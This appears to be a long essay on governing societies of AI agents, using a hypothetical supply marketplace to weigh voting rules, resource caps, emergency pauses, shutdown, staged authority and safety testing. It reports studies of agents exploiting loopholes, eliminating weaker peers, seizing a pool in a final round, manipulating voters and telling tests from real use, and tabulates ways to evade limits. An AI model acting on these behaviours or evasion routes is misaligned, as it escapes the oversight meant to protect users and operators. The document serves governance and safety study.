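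Voting by owner is better for routine matters such as delivery deadlines, if the register can identify companies under common control. It avoids the obvious problem with selling votes to the highest bidder, but it still leaves out everyone who owns no agent.

Giving all 50,000 patients a vote might not fix this. If only 1% took part, 251 people could decide the result, and a supplier might organise that many fairly easily. A panel of patients chosen at random would be harder to pack, and its members would have time to hear the arguments. The panel could have a veto over rules that affect safety, while owners voted on the rest. Someone independent would have to draw the names, and the constitution would have to define which rules affect safety, because otherwise the operator could classify every surcharge as routine.

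### Deadlock, speed and too many cases

A body that can block bad rules can also block good ones. When Fei and colleagues tested the Tang reviewer with Kimi, it rejected some plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval.

The researchers' software has an optional feature that approves a plan after a set number of rejections. This would end the loop, but it would also let the marketplace operator resubmit its ranking rule until the reviewer ran out of rejections. Keeping the existing rule after, say, three rejections would be safer, although whoever benefits from that rule could then win by refusing to compromise. For disputes over patient safety, the stricter version of the rule could apply until the bodies agree.

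The number of objections needed to block an order also matters. Suppose each of three independent reviewers misses 10% of abuses and wrongly objects to 5% of honest orders.

| Objections needed to block an order | Abuses missed | Honest orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.7% |

One objection might be enough to block a change to the voting rules, since such changes are rare and could do lasting damage. Requiring two makes more sense for ordinary orders, because a marketplace that blocked one honest order in seven would soon lose its customers.

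Separate bodies also take longer to decide than a single one. Goujon hopes that agents can reach agreement among themselves within half a second in 95% of cases, but a human panel needs hours or days. In AgentCity, software freezes suspicious work at once and humans judge it later. Human consent should be required before acting only for decisions that can wait or that nobody could undo.

Freezing a supplier's account before a hearing works only if the hearing comes soon. Suppose the marketplace handles 100,000 orders a day and one in a thousand leads to a dispute, which makes 100 cases a day. A panel of five people that spends half an hour on each case and sits for six hours a day decides 12. After 30 days, 2,640 cases are waiting, and a supplier with a new case can expect a hearing in 220 days. By then an honest supplier may have gone out of business, and the software that froze its account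 has in effect decided the case.

If panels of five heard all 100 cases, about 42 judges would be needed. Ten would be enough if 95 small cases each went to a single judge and panels heard the other five. Losers in the small cases would need a right of appeal to a panel, which would add some work. Requiring accusers to pay a returnable deposit, like the one that deters false reports, would also make it expensive for a supplier facing a serious charge to delay its case by filing hundreds of trivial complaints.

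AI could help by collecting records and sorting cases, but an agent that decides which complaints the judges see has much of their power. The judges should therefore read a random sample of the complaints it dismisses. If 3 in a sample of 100 deserved a hearing, then about 300 of every 10,000 dismissed complaints probably did too, although with a sample that small the true number could easily be more than twice as high.

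## Limits on money, computing power, copies and lifespan

Separate bodies can check one another only while no participant can outspend, outnumber or outlast the rest. A panel that hears 12 cases a day, for example, can't restrain a supplier that can afford to file a hundred. The marketplace therefore also needs limits on what its members can accumulate.

| Limit | What it controls | Where to enforce it | How to evade it |
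|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | How much an agent can commit in a month | The payment system | Split a purchase among several agents, or promise to pay later |
| Stored wealth | How much a society can save for later use | Banks and other firms that hold its accounts | Prepay for computing, or park money with a friendly firm |
| Computing power | How much work agents can do at once | Cloud companies, or the chips themselves | Rent from another provider, or buy finished work from other agents |
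| Number of copies | How many agents can act at the same time | The host that starts them, using the register | Run copies elsewhere, or give one agent fifty jobs |
| Tool permissions | Which kinds of action an agent can take | Each tool's own access check | Ask an agent that has the tool |
| Market share | How far buyers depend on one seller | The marketplace's ordering system | Sell through an affiliated company |
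| Time in a role | How long one party can coordinate the others | The register, which cancels the role's key | Hand over to a copy, or keep advising the successor |

Most of these evasions shift activity to something the limit doesn't cover. For example, a cap of 20 copies does little if each copy can use ten times as much computing power. The limits therefore work better when they are combined and apply to the total under common ownership.

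### Spending and computing power

Even well-meant agents can run up large bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no budget and no rule for when to stop.

Ye and Tan would give each agent a contract that caps its running time, its cost, its calls to a model and its tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Software outside the agent tracks its use and stops the agent at the limit. They tested this on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With limits, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% fewer than without limits, and solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but 70 problems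 are too few to show that the limits did no harm. The limited agents also got at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token limit alone did not cause the drop in token use.

The software can check usage only between calls, because it receives the total when a call ends. In another of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A limit should therefore be well below the level that would cause serious harm.

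Computing power is a more basic constraint than money. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an agent cannot run without it, whatever its goals. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes enforcing the limit inside the chip, which would run an agent only under a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date. Affected people would vote on renewing the licence, but they could not raise it above a ceiling based on outside safety tests. The hardware is still at the prototype stage.

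Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal suits agents whose harm is reversible and grows with the computing power they use. It would not stop the marketplace operator from favouring its own supplier, because changing a ranking takes almost no computing power.

### Copies and tools

Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that starts 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. These could count as one agent or as 18. Counting running programs is easier than deciding which, but a single program can conduct fifty negotiations. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes limiting what all the copies do in total and registering each copy separately. As with the cap on gloves, the owner would then get no more orders by running more copies.

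A copy should also start with no more authority than its source. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, follows this rule when it creates a new agent from an old one's history.

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law deal with "algorithmic corporations", companies that humans own and AIs run, so that it doesn't have to count agents. They expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage owners from creating thousands. But owners might still pay it to limit what victims can recover, the danger Zucca describes, unless the law makes affiliated companies liable for one another.

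Tool permissions can grow without anyone deciding to extend them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. It recommends a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, a tool changes, or the agent delegates to another agent.

Numerical limits can loosen in the same way. In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang let an agent use tools 40 times per task by default, but the limit can be set anywhere from 5 to 200. Whoever controls the setting could raise the limit fivefold without breaking the rules.

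### Reserves that grow 20% a month

A monthly spending limit doesn't stop a society from saving. Suppose the marketplace's agents manage reserves of 100 units that grow by 20% a month. After 12 months the reserves reach

100 × 1.2¹² ≈ 892

A fixed cap of 200 would take effect in the fourth month, when the reserves would otherwise reach 207. From the fifth month on, the society would earn 40 units a month that it couldn't keep. The table compares this cap with two rules that return money to the principals.

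| Rule | Reserves after 12 months | Returned to principals |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 892 | 0 |
| Fixed cap of 200 | 200 | 0, with up to 327 to spend or forgo |
| Cap of 200, with the surplus returned | 200 | 327 |
| Half of each month's gain returned, with no cap | 314 | 214 |

The fixed cap does not determine what happens to the 327 units. The society could lower its fees so that it never earns them, which would help its members. It could also spend them on years of prepaid computing or a stake in a glove factory, and its power would keep growing while its balance stayed at 200.

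Returning the surplus prevents this, but it leaves the society and its principals with 527 units between them instead of 892, unless the principals invest their share. Returning half the gain only slows the growth, and the reserves would still pass 892 in the 23rd month.

The returned money also gives power to whoever receives it. A principal entitled to 60% would get 196 of the 327 units and could use them to start a second society with its own cap of 200. The cap should therefore cover all societies under common control and count prepaid services and loans as well as cash.

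A fixed cap also goes out of date. If orders triple, 200 units may no longer cover refunds. Setting the cap at three months of running costs would solve that, but it would give the society a reason to inflate its costs.

### When votes follow wealth

Wealth is more dangerous when it buys votes, as it does in most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), the code-based organisations that Argentina's bill would recognise. DAO members typically vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Those who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes to someone else, who then votes with the combined weight.

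*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs as they stood on October 5, 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 41.6% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 97.8%.

In the median DAO, votes cast on recent proposals came to only about 4.3% of all tokens, so someone holding about 2.2% could decide the result.

A quorum, the minimum vote needed for a valid decision, is supposed to prevent this. But in 24 of the 38 DAOs where the delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could do so alone. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so the delegates could not have passed anything. Raising the quorum to stop one delegate from deciding alone can therefore leave the delegates unable to decide anything.

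These figures do not show that anyone has captured a DAO. A delegate who meets the quorum can still lose the vote, and Madhwal and colleagues found no evidence on whether large delegates work together. They also counted accounts, and one person may control several. They did not compare token voting with another voting rule, so it is unclear how much of the concentration comes from token voting.

Delegation may make the concentration worse. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, note that a popular website for choosing delegates sorts them by voting power, so those who already have the most votes are the easiest to find. They also examined discussions from 14 DAO forums and found that delegates' records often did not match the priorities of the people they represented. This finding is tentative because they used language models to infer those priorities from forum posts.

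Other rules keep many holders from voting at all. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs, 36 of which require holders to register their tokens before a vote. In 32 of those 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens.

Nineteen of the 48 DAOs also had no limit on creating new tokens. If a simple majority can approve new tokens, someone with 51 of 100 could vote to receive 100 more. They would then hold 151 of 200, or 75.5%, enough to change rules that need a two-thirds majority. On the marketplace, the ranking rules made one supplier the largest, and votes in proportion to sales would let that supplier help write those rules.

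### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting makes each extra vote more expensive. One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, so a member who commits w tokens gets √w votes. A member who commits 100 times as many tokens as another gets only ten times as many votes. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that the largest holders lose relative power when a system switches to this rule.

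The benefit depends on each person having one account. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) explains that splitting tokens evenly among n accounts multiplies the votes by √n:

n × √(w ÷ n) = √(n × w)

Under quadratic voting, a holder with 10,000 tokens in one account gets 100 votes. Splitting the tokens evenly across 100 accounts raises the total to 1,000 votes, and splitting them across 10,000 accounts raises it to 10,000, as many as under ordinary token voting. Quadratic voting is therefore a poor choice wherever Sybil attacks are easy.

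Checking identities would not stop two real people from trading votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each have 100 tokens and care about different projects. If each spends them all on their own project, each project gets √100, or 10, votes. If both split their tokens evenly between the projects, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14 votes.

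Quadratic voting is also hard to explain. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider warns that complicated rules may give more power to technical experts. A hospital manager who can't work out how many votes a budget buys may leave the decision to someone who can.

### Equal budgets and auctions

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes giving people's agents equal buying power, regardless of their owners' wealth. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue.

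The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by an "envy test". The result passes if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose the hospital group and the hotel chain each get 100 credits, and leftover credits are worth their face value. The hospital group pays 80 for tomorrow's first delivery slot, which is worth only 30 to the hotel chain. The hotel chain pays 60 for a set of price forecasts, which are worth 10 to the hospital group. The hotel chain would value the hospital group's slot and 20 leftover credits at 50, but its own forecasts and 40 leftover credits are worth at least 100 to it. The hospital group would also value the hotel chain's bundle at 50 and prefer its own, so the auction passes.

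Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they bid. A stronger agent might work out that 50 credits would win the slot, when a weaker agent would have paid 80. Over many auctions, this could bring back much of the inequality the equal budgets were meant to remove. The unequal bargains in Anthropic's Project Deal suggest this is a serious problem, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge it. They also acknowledge that people who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other way to be heard.

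The proposal doesn't stop firms from buying extra credits with ordinary money, which would make budgets unequal, or from saving credits for a year and outbidding everyone in a shortage. Banning purchases and making credits expire each month would help with both problems. It is also unclear what should count as an equal budget. One budget per firm would give a hospital group with 50,000 patients the same amount as a caterer serving 500 pupils, while a budget based on the number of people served would reward firms for exaggerating that number.

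### Expiry dates, renewal votes and rotation

An agent that passed its tests in March may be less reliable by September, even if nobody has changed the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces this decline to the agent's memory and maintenance. Summaries leave out details, the agent recalls similar memories instead of the right one, and outdated facts remain after a correction. An agent's permissions should therefore expire unless someone checks the agent again and renews them.

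A renewal vote could also show whether people still want the agent. In Chandra and colleagues' design, supporters and opponents pay into separate funds. Each side's strength is the sum of the square roots of its payments, squared, which favours many small payments over one large one. Five supporters who pay 4 units each, or 20 in total, have a strength of (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who pays 36 has a strength of 36. The supporters therefore lead by 64.

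Like quadratic voting, this calculation can be exploited with false accounts. If the opponent splits the 36 units equally among nine such accounts, the opposition's strength becomes (9 × 2)² = 324 and the agent loses its licence. Chandra and colleagues assume someone else has verified that every voter is a different person. They regard the main unsolved problem as the risk that the agent itself could manipulate voters, and an agent that talks to thousands of customers every day would have many chances to do so.

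The design can also require a larger lead to start an agent than to keep it running, so that close votes don't repeatedly switch a service on and off. But if starting required a lead of 70 and continuing required 40, an existing agent with a lead of 64 would keep running, while an identical new agent with the same lead could not start.

Term limits for coordinators are easy to evade if they apply only to individual agents. The July founder passed its notes within a day to a successor with the same task. On the marketplace, an owner could replace a coordinator every six months with a copy that has the same instructions and memory. The limit should apply to the owner, and perhaps also to the model, since a new owner's agent may make the same mistakes if it runs on the same model.

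Very short terms waste experience. If a coordinator needs two weeks to learn the job, it spends about 8% of a six-month term learning, and nearly half of a one-month term. If three coordinators serve staggered terms, two experienced ones remain whenever one is replaced. Rotation can also give more power to those who don't rotate. Schneider observes that power online tends to shift to the people who can run the servers, or to those who employ them. If coordinators change every six months and the operator never does, the coordinators may come to depend on the operator's advice.

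### Emergency pauses

A pause can stop harm while people find out what went wrong. Madhwal and colleagues ask what an emergency power can stop, what triggers it, who holds it, how long it lasts, and who reviews its use. An official who can halt glove orders for a day is much less dangerous than one who can replace the marketplace's software, even if both are called "guardians".

After someone found a security flaw in November 2023, the lending service Aave paused the affected markets, and its members then managed the recovery through ordinary votes. At Compound, another lending service, members approved a faulty upgrade in September 2021 that paid out tokens by mistake. A pause could not bring those tokens back, and the repair had to go through the same slow voting process as any other change.

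*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) separates pausing an agent, revoking its authority and terminating it, so the marketplace can respond in proportion to the problem. It can pause an agent that is behaving strangely, revoke the authority of one that has been hijacked, and terminate an agent only after saving its final state as evidence. Chandra and colleagues also prefer a pause followed by a review to an instant kill switch, partly because people could misuse the switch.

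Automatic pauses also need limits. In AgentCity, three freezes within 20 minutes normally trigger an emergency stop, but an agent with the highest reputation can be allowed up to three more freezes. This allowance protects a reliable agent from false alarms, but it also gives extra time to an attacker who has spent months building a good reputation.

### When an institution ends

If the agents were switched off, the marketplace would still hold deposits, contracts and records, and hospitals would still expect deliveries. Its constitution should name in advance a trustee to close the marketplace, preferably one that does not work for the operator.

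The trustee would first stop new business and then withdraw the agents' authority. In *L3M*, retiring an agent also retires all its subagents, starting with those furthest down the chain. The agent loses its authority at once and its memory later, which leaves time to save evidence.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a blocked agent may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems, and so remain a threat. The trustee should also remove the agent from every access list and transfer or shut down whatever it owned.

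Records should last longer than the marketplace, because a patient may sue over faulty gloves years later. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes taking retired agents off the active register while preserving their reputations and contracts for investigators. An outside archive should hold these records, with private details sealed. Buyers and suppliers should also get copies of their own histories in a format that other marketplaces can read.

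The trustee needs to decide on each contract individually, and could complete an order already on a lorry, transfer a year-long supply contract if both sides agree, and cancel and refund the rest.

Property is harder to divide when there is not enough to pay everyone. Suppose the marketplace has $2 million, including $900,000 of members' deposits, and owes other creditors $1.4 million. If the deposits are in separate accounts, members get all of them back and the other creditors share $1.1 million, or about 79 cents for each dollar owed. If the operator has mixed the money together, everyone gets about 87 cents per dollar, and the school caterer would lose part of its deposit to pay debts it had nothing to do with.

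Hospitals will still need gloves while the marketplace closes. If keeping essential orders going costs $10,000 a day and a hospital needs 90 days to switch suppliers, the marketplace should set aside $900,000 for its own closure. A cap on reserves should exclude this fund, but only the trustee should be able to spend it. Hospitals should also practise ordering without the marketplace, because the money won't help if their staff have forgotten how.

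Cutting off an agent's money may not end it if it runs on a blockchain. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that such an agent only freezes when its funds run out, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending more. They respond with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. If no heir comes forward, a community votes on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a common pool. Because turnout is low in today's decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), the pool might fill up quickly. Hu and Fangting then attack their own design, first with criminals who falsely declare an owner dead and later with an agent that invents a human heir so it can inherit itself.

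### What the limits cost

A limit that prevents a disaster may also prevent much useful work. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls one such loss "under-delegation", as when an expensive engineer does routine work that an agent could do safely. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents solved 86% of logic puzzles with a 90-second limit and a moderate amount of extended reasoning, but 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning. If the marketplace made its fraud checks that brief to save on computing, it might lose more money to fraud than it saved.

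Limits can also drive business to rivals that have none. If a capped marketplace turns away urgent orders and 60% of trade moves to an uncapped one, the cap applies to only the remaining 40%. Rules for banks and cloud companies would cover both marketplaces, at least within one country. Large public buyers such as hospitals could refuse to use marketplaces without limits, although this would be hard to keep up during a shortage.

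Whoever sets a cap gains power from it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators set maximum levels of "agency" for AI systems. The body that defined and measured agency could decide which companies stayed in business. Chandra and colleagues' licences have a similar problem, since whoever holds the signing key decides which agents run. Requiring three of five independent key-holders to sign would stop any one of them from acting alone, but any three could still refuse a licence to a competitor they disliked. A refused applicant should get written reasons and an appeal to someone who holds no key.

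Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues more broadly against keeping technology below a fixed threshold. Its example is the social critic Ivan Illich, who wanted to limit vehicles to 15 miles per hour so that cars would not displace bicycles. It objects that such thinking ignores what larger systems can achieve. It says that "Freedom has never depended on power being small" and that what matters is whether power answers to more than one authority. This is a good argument against permanent caps on institutions that others can inspect and correct, but a weaker one when power grows faster than anyone can inspect it. If a marketplace's reserves grew 20% a month, an auditor who visited once a year would find them almost nine times as large as when it last approved them.

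## Testing governance before granting more authority

A cap that suits a new marketplace will be too tight for one that has worked well for years, so somebody has to decide when to raise it. Under staged authority, an agent society gets more resources or permissions only after its controls pass stated tests, and loses them if it fails later tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach for agent systems in general, with clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing them.

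### A ladder with four stages

The marketplace could move from play money to open trade in four stages. The figures below are illustrative, and a real marketplace would need its own.

| | 1. Closed simulation | 2. Shadow running | 3. Small pilot | 4. Open dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Play money | Play money, at live prices | $50,000 a month in total | $2 million a month in total |
| Agents | Up to 1,000 | Up to 100 | 20, from three buyers and five suppliers | Up to 500, from any registered organisation |
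| Tools | Simulated tools only | Reading live orders and stock levels | Ordering and paying, with human approval above $1,000 | Ordering, paying, signing contracts and hiring outside agents |
| Tests to pass | 300 clean runs of each power test | 90 days without a serious error in the orders agents propose | Six months without a severe breach, and a successful shutdown drill | All the earlier tests again, every year |
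| Who decides | Outside testers | The three buyers and an outside reviewer | A majority of buyers, a majority of suppliers, and an outside reviewer | The same people decide whether it stays |
| What sends it back | Any severe failure restarts the count | An error that the simulation should have revealed | An unauthorised payment, or an agent that ignores a judge's order | One owner with over 25% of orders, appeals that wait over 30 days, or a failed retest |

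In shadow running, agents see real orders and decide what they would do, but nobody carries out their decisions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) uses this method for robot software. A new component runs beside the old one on the same live inputs, and engineers compare the two. On a marketplace, suppliers can't react to orders that nobody places, so only the pilot would show whether the agents push prices up.

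No stage can replace the others. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that simulation allows controlled debugging, while a field trial reveals real operating conditions but can do harm. The first stage allows more agents than any later one so that problems of scale appear where they do no harm.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a similar progression. It warns that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, which can hide coordination problems. The buyers should therefore raise the $1,000 approval limit gradually during the pilot. Otherwise, the agents will first trade without close supervision when they have $2 million to spend.

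*CAGE-1* (2026) defines levels of authority for company agents, based on what a single agent may do. They range from working in a sandbox, to preparing actions for human approval, to carrying out whole workflows under continuous monitoring. A society of agents also needs limits on what its members do in total, such as the monthly budgets in the table above.

Demoting the marketplace to an earlier stage should be easier than promoting it. The operator has no vote on promotion because it earns more as the marketplace grows. An official on duty should be able to send the marketplace back a stage immediately, with a review within 72 hours. The official could also demote only part of the marketplace. *Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes removing a component, returning it to shadow running, and restricting it to safer settings. For example, a purchasing agent that places a strange order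 for gloves might still be allowed to buy stationery while someone investigates.

### When researchers replaced the agents

The ladder relies on the assumption that a test passed by this year's agents is evidence about next year's. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this assumption in a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow. Five agents there had standing duties, such as drawing water and hauling ore. Software outside the agents checked every attempted act against the state of the world, then either accepted it into a permanent ledger or refused it and gave a reason.

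Before the experiments, the researchers named five guarantees:

- There is only one accepted history.
- The software refuses every invalid act and gives a reason.
- Agents can recover their duties from the institution's records alone.
- The software never accepts the same work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then kept the institution fixed and interfered with the agents, which were originally simple programs rather than language models.

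| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Removed the filter on what agents stored as beliefs | Stored beliefs rose from 817 to about 44,000, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 a week |
| Stopped the agents in mid-task and started fresh ones | The new agents recovered their duties and were working 20 simulated minutes after the stop |
| Replaced all five agents with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Accepted acts in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429 |
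| Told the agents about goods that had never existed | Agents that trusted the source made about 900 futile attempts per run to act on the claim, and agents that distrusted it made none |

All five guarantees held in every run. The software blocked all 5,455 attempts to use the imaginary goods. Even the language model, which kept no memory of its own, could resume its duties after a restart by reading the information the institution provided.

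Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that only four of the guarantees faced a real challenge. All 2,581 of the language model's reports that it had finished a duty were true, so it is unknown whether the software would have caught a false one. The researchers argue that the software's refusal of invalid acts was worth testing, just as engineers have to test whether databases designed to stay consistent do so under load, though the result may seem unsurprising because the software was written to refuse such acts.

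The more serious gap is that no agent had anything to gain by bypassing the ledger. The researchers confused, stopped, replaced and misled their agents but never rewarded one for finding a loophole. In X's experiments with restricted files, DeepSeek V3.2 found a loophole without prompting. The researchers also tested only one language model and ran most Copperhollow conditions only three times.

In separate experiments, the researchers kept the agents fixed and changed how the institution judged sabotage in the mine. One added rule required each warning to include a record of the reading it had replaced, which cut false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts. When the researchers corrupted that record, false accusations rose about tenfold, but the number of verdicts stayed the same and one routine health check improved. Tests of the marketplace's judges should therefore include cases with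 known answers, because the judges could close as many cases as expected while blaming the wrong suppliers.

### When a researcher changed one rule

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) did roughly the reverse, keeping the agents and the task fixed and changing a single rule. Three agents with 12 units between them had up to three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. If they fell short in an early round, the rule determined which agent was eliminated (a stand-in for shutting an agent down or cutting its permissions). If they were still short at the end, all the remaining agents were eliminated.

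Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10 in total. The two richer agents can cover this between them. But under a rule that eliminates the poorest agent, they can withhold their units in the first round, let the agent with 1 unit be eliminated, and contribute later.

Chen tried 228 combinations of wealth and target, with five rules and seven models, in 33,924 games. Every agent in a game used the same model. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated.

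| Model | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

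Changing the rule moved the result by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Waiting until the end was safest for six models, but eliminating the richest was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and most dangerous for four others. Eliminating the poorest was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 settings.

The wording of the rule also mattered. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule named the poorest as the target. When Chen deleted the sentence naming the target and left the payoffs unchanged, the figure fell to 22%. In three-round games without that sentence, it was 65%, because the agents could work out the rule from who was eliminated first. If the marketplace announced that it would suspend the smallest supplier whenever the refund fund ran short, the larger suppliers might well let the fund run short.

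Chen does not expect these numbers to carry over to a real society, because three agents that cannot talk to one another make a very simple one. A real society can be tested the same way, by setting the highest acceptable failure rates and then running the test with the actual models and rules.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Copperhollow's guarantees survived a change of model because software enforced them directly, while Chen's results changed with the model because they depended on what the agents chose to do. The marketplace can therefore test its payment limit mainly by attacking the payment software, but it would need to retest its voting rules with each new mix of models.

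### Tests aimed at power

Ordinary tests check whether agents fill orders and obey rules. A society could pass them while one member gained the ability to decide what all the others could do. Five additional tests check for this danger.

Testers can start by giving one agent a hundred times the usual budget and instructing it to gain as much advantage as it can. It needs this instruction because the agents in the simulated Nepalese town hardly spent their money, and a rich agent that does nothing would pass any test. The testers should compare these runs with otherwise identical ones without the rich agent, checking whether hospitals can still buy gloves elsewhere and whether any rules have changed in the rich agent's favour. Some runs should have a known last day, since the GPT-4o king in Borah's simulation waited until the final round to take most of the pool.

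Next, they can remove the main coordinator without warning. In half the runs they should remove a randomly chosen agent instead, to separate the effect of losing the coordinator from the disruption that any removal causes. The July 2026 incident didn't allow this comparison because the coordinators and many ordinary members stopped at the same time. The marketplace passes if deliveries recover quickly, the coordinator's delegated permissions end when it is removed, and its owner can't simply install a copy in the same job.

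A hidden bias is harder to detect. Testers could make every agent, including the reviewers, slightly more willing to trust listings that contain a certain phrase, then check whether the courier's records or a human complaint exposed the error. AI judges might share the bias, so the testers should score the results against their own list of false listings.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing human judges by slipping known errors into the queue and measuring how many they catch at a realistic workload. Suppose a panel catches 18 of 20 planted errors when it has 12 cases a day, but only 9 when it has 50. The marketplace passes if it slows the agents down, pauses low-priority work or calls in more judges before the panel's workload reaches 50 cases a day, rather than asking the judges to concentrate harder.

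Finally, some runs must last long enough for roles to become difficult to change. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that short simulations miss behaviour that appears only after agents have adapted to one another. Testers can measure how entrenched a coordinator has become by removing it in week 2 of some runs and week 52 of others. If recovery takes one day after the week 2 removal and three weeks after the week 52 removal, the coordinator has become much harder to replace, even if its share of the work never changed. A simulation can cover a year of trading overnight, but it can't show a hospital's staff forgetting how to buy supplies, so part of this test has to wait for the pilot.

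### What a clean record proves

Suppose the marketplace completes ten runs without a severe failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, explain how medical researchers use this to find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open. They look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

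highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 26%, though the true rate may be far lower. The 31% given for Claude's ten clean runs in the corruption study comes from a stricter two-sided interval.

| Independent clean runs | Highest rate still compatible | Chance that a society with a 1% failure rate gets this record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
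| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Showing that a rate is below 1% takes exactly 299 clean runs. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on what a run represents. If each run covers a month of trading, a 1% rate means about an 11% chance of a severe failure within a year. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that showing a rate below 0.01% would take almost 30,000 clean runs. Clean runs alone can't show that very rare disasters are unlikely enough, so the marketplace needs other protection, such as software that blocks the harmful act.

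The runs also have to be independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten slight variations of each, the results within each group will resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 158 independent runs (300 ÷ 1.9), and the highest rate compatible with the results nearly doubles to 1.9%. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by an expert as one trial if each attack is based on the result of the last.

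Repeating a test often enough can also produce a clean record. A society that fails a quarter of its runs has a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. If the operator can attempt the ten runs five times and report only the best attempt, the chance rises to 25%. The outside testers should therefore register every attempt in advance and restart the count of clean runs after any change that follows a failure.

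Passing a test means little if a broken marketplace would also have passed. Kaur recommends trying the test on a system with a known fault. Suppose the test fails 90% of marketplaces with a deliberately corrupt ranking rule and 10% of sound ones. A sound marketplace is then nine times as likely to pass as a corrupt one, so a pass is strong evidence that a marketplace is sound. If the test instead failed 85% of sound marketplaces, a sound one would be only 1.5 times as likely to pass as a corrupt one.

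Lasting societies pose a further problem because their members can build on partial successes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, each of which an agent tries and fails ten times in testing. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if it keeps the steps it has completed. Agents that share a permanent message board are closer to the second case, since one can leave a stolen password for the next.

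### Why the tests may not match real use

All these calculations depend on agents behaving the same way in the test as they would outside it, but many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as one or the other. Its four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also scored well above chance.

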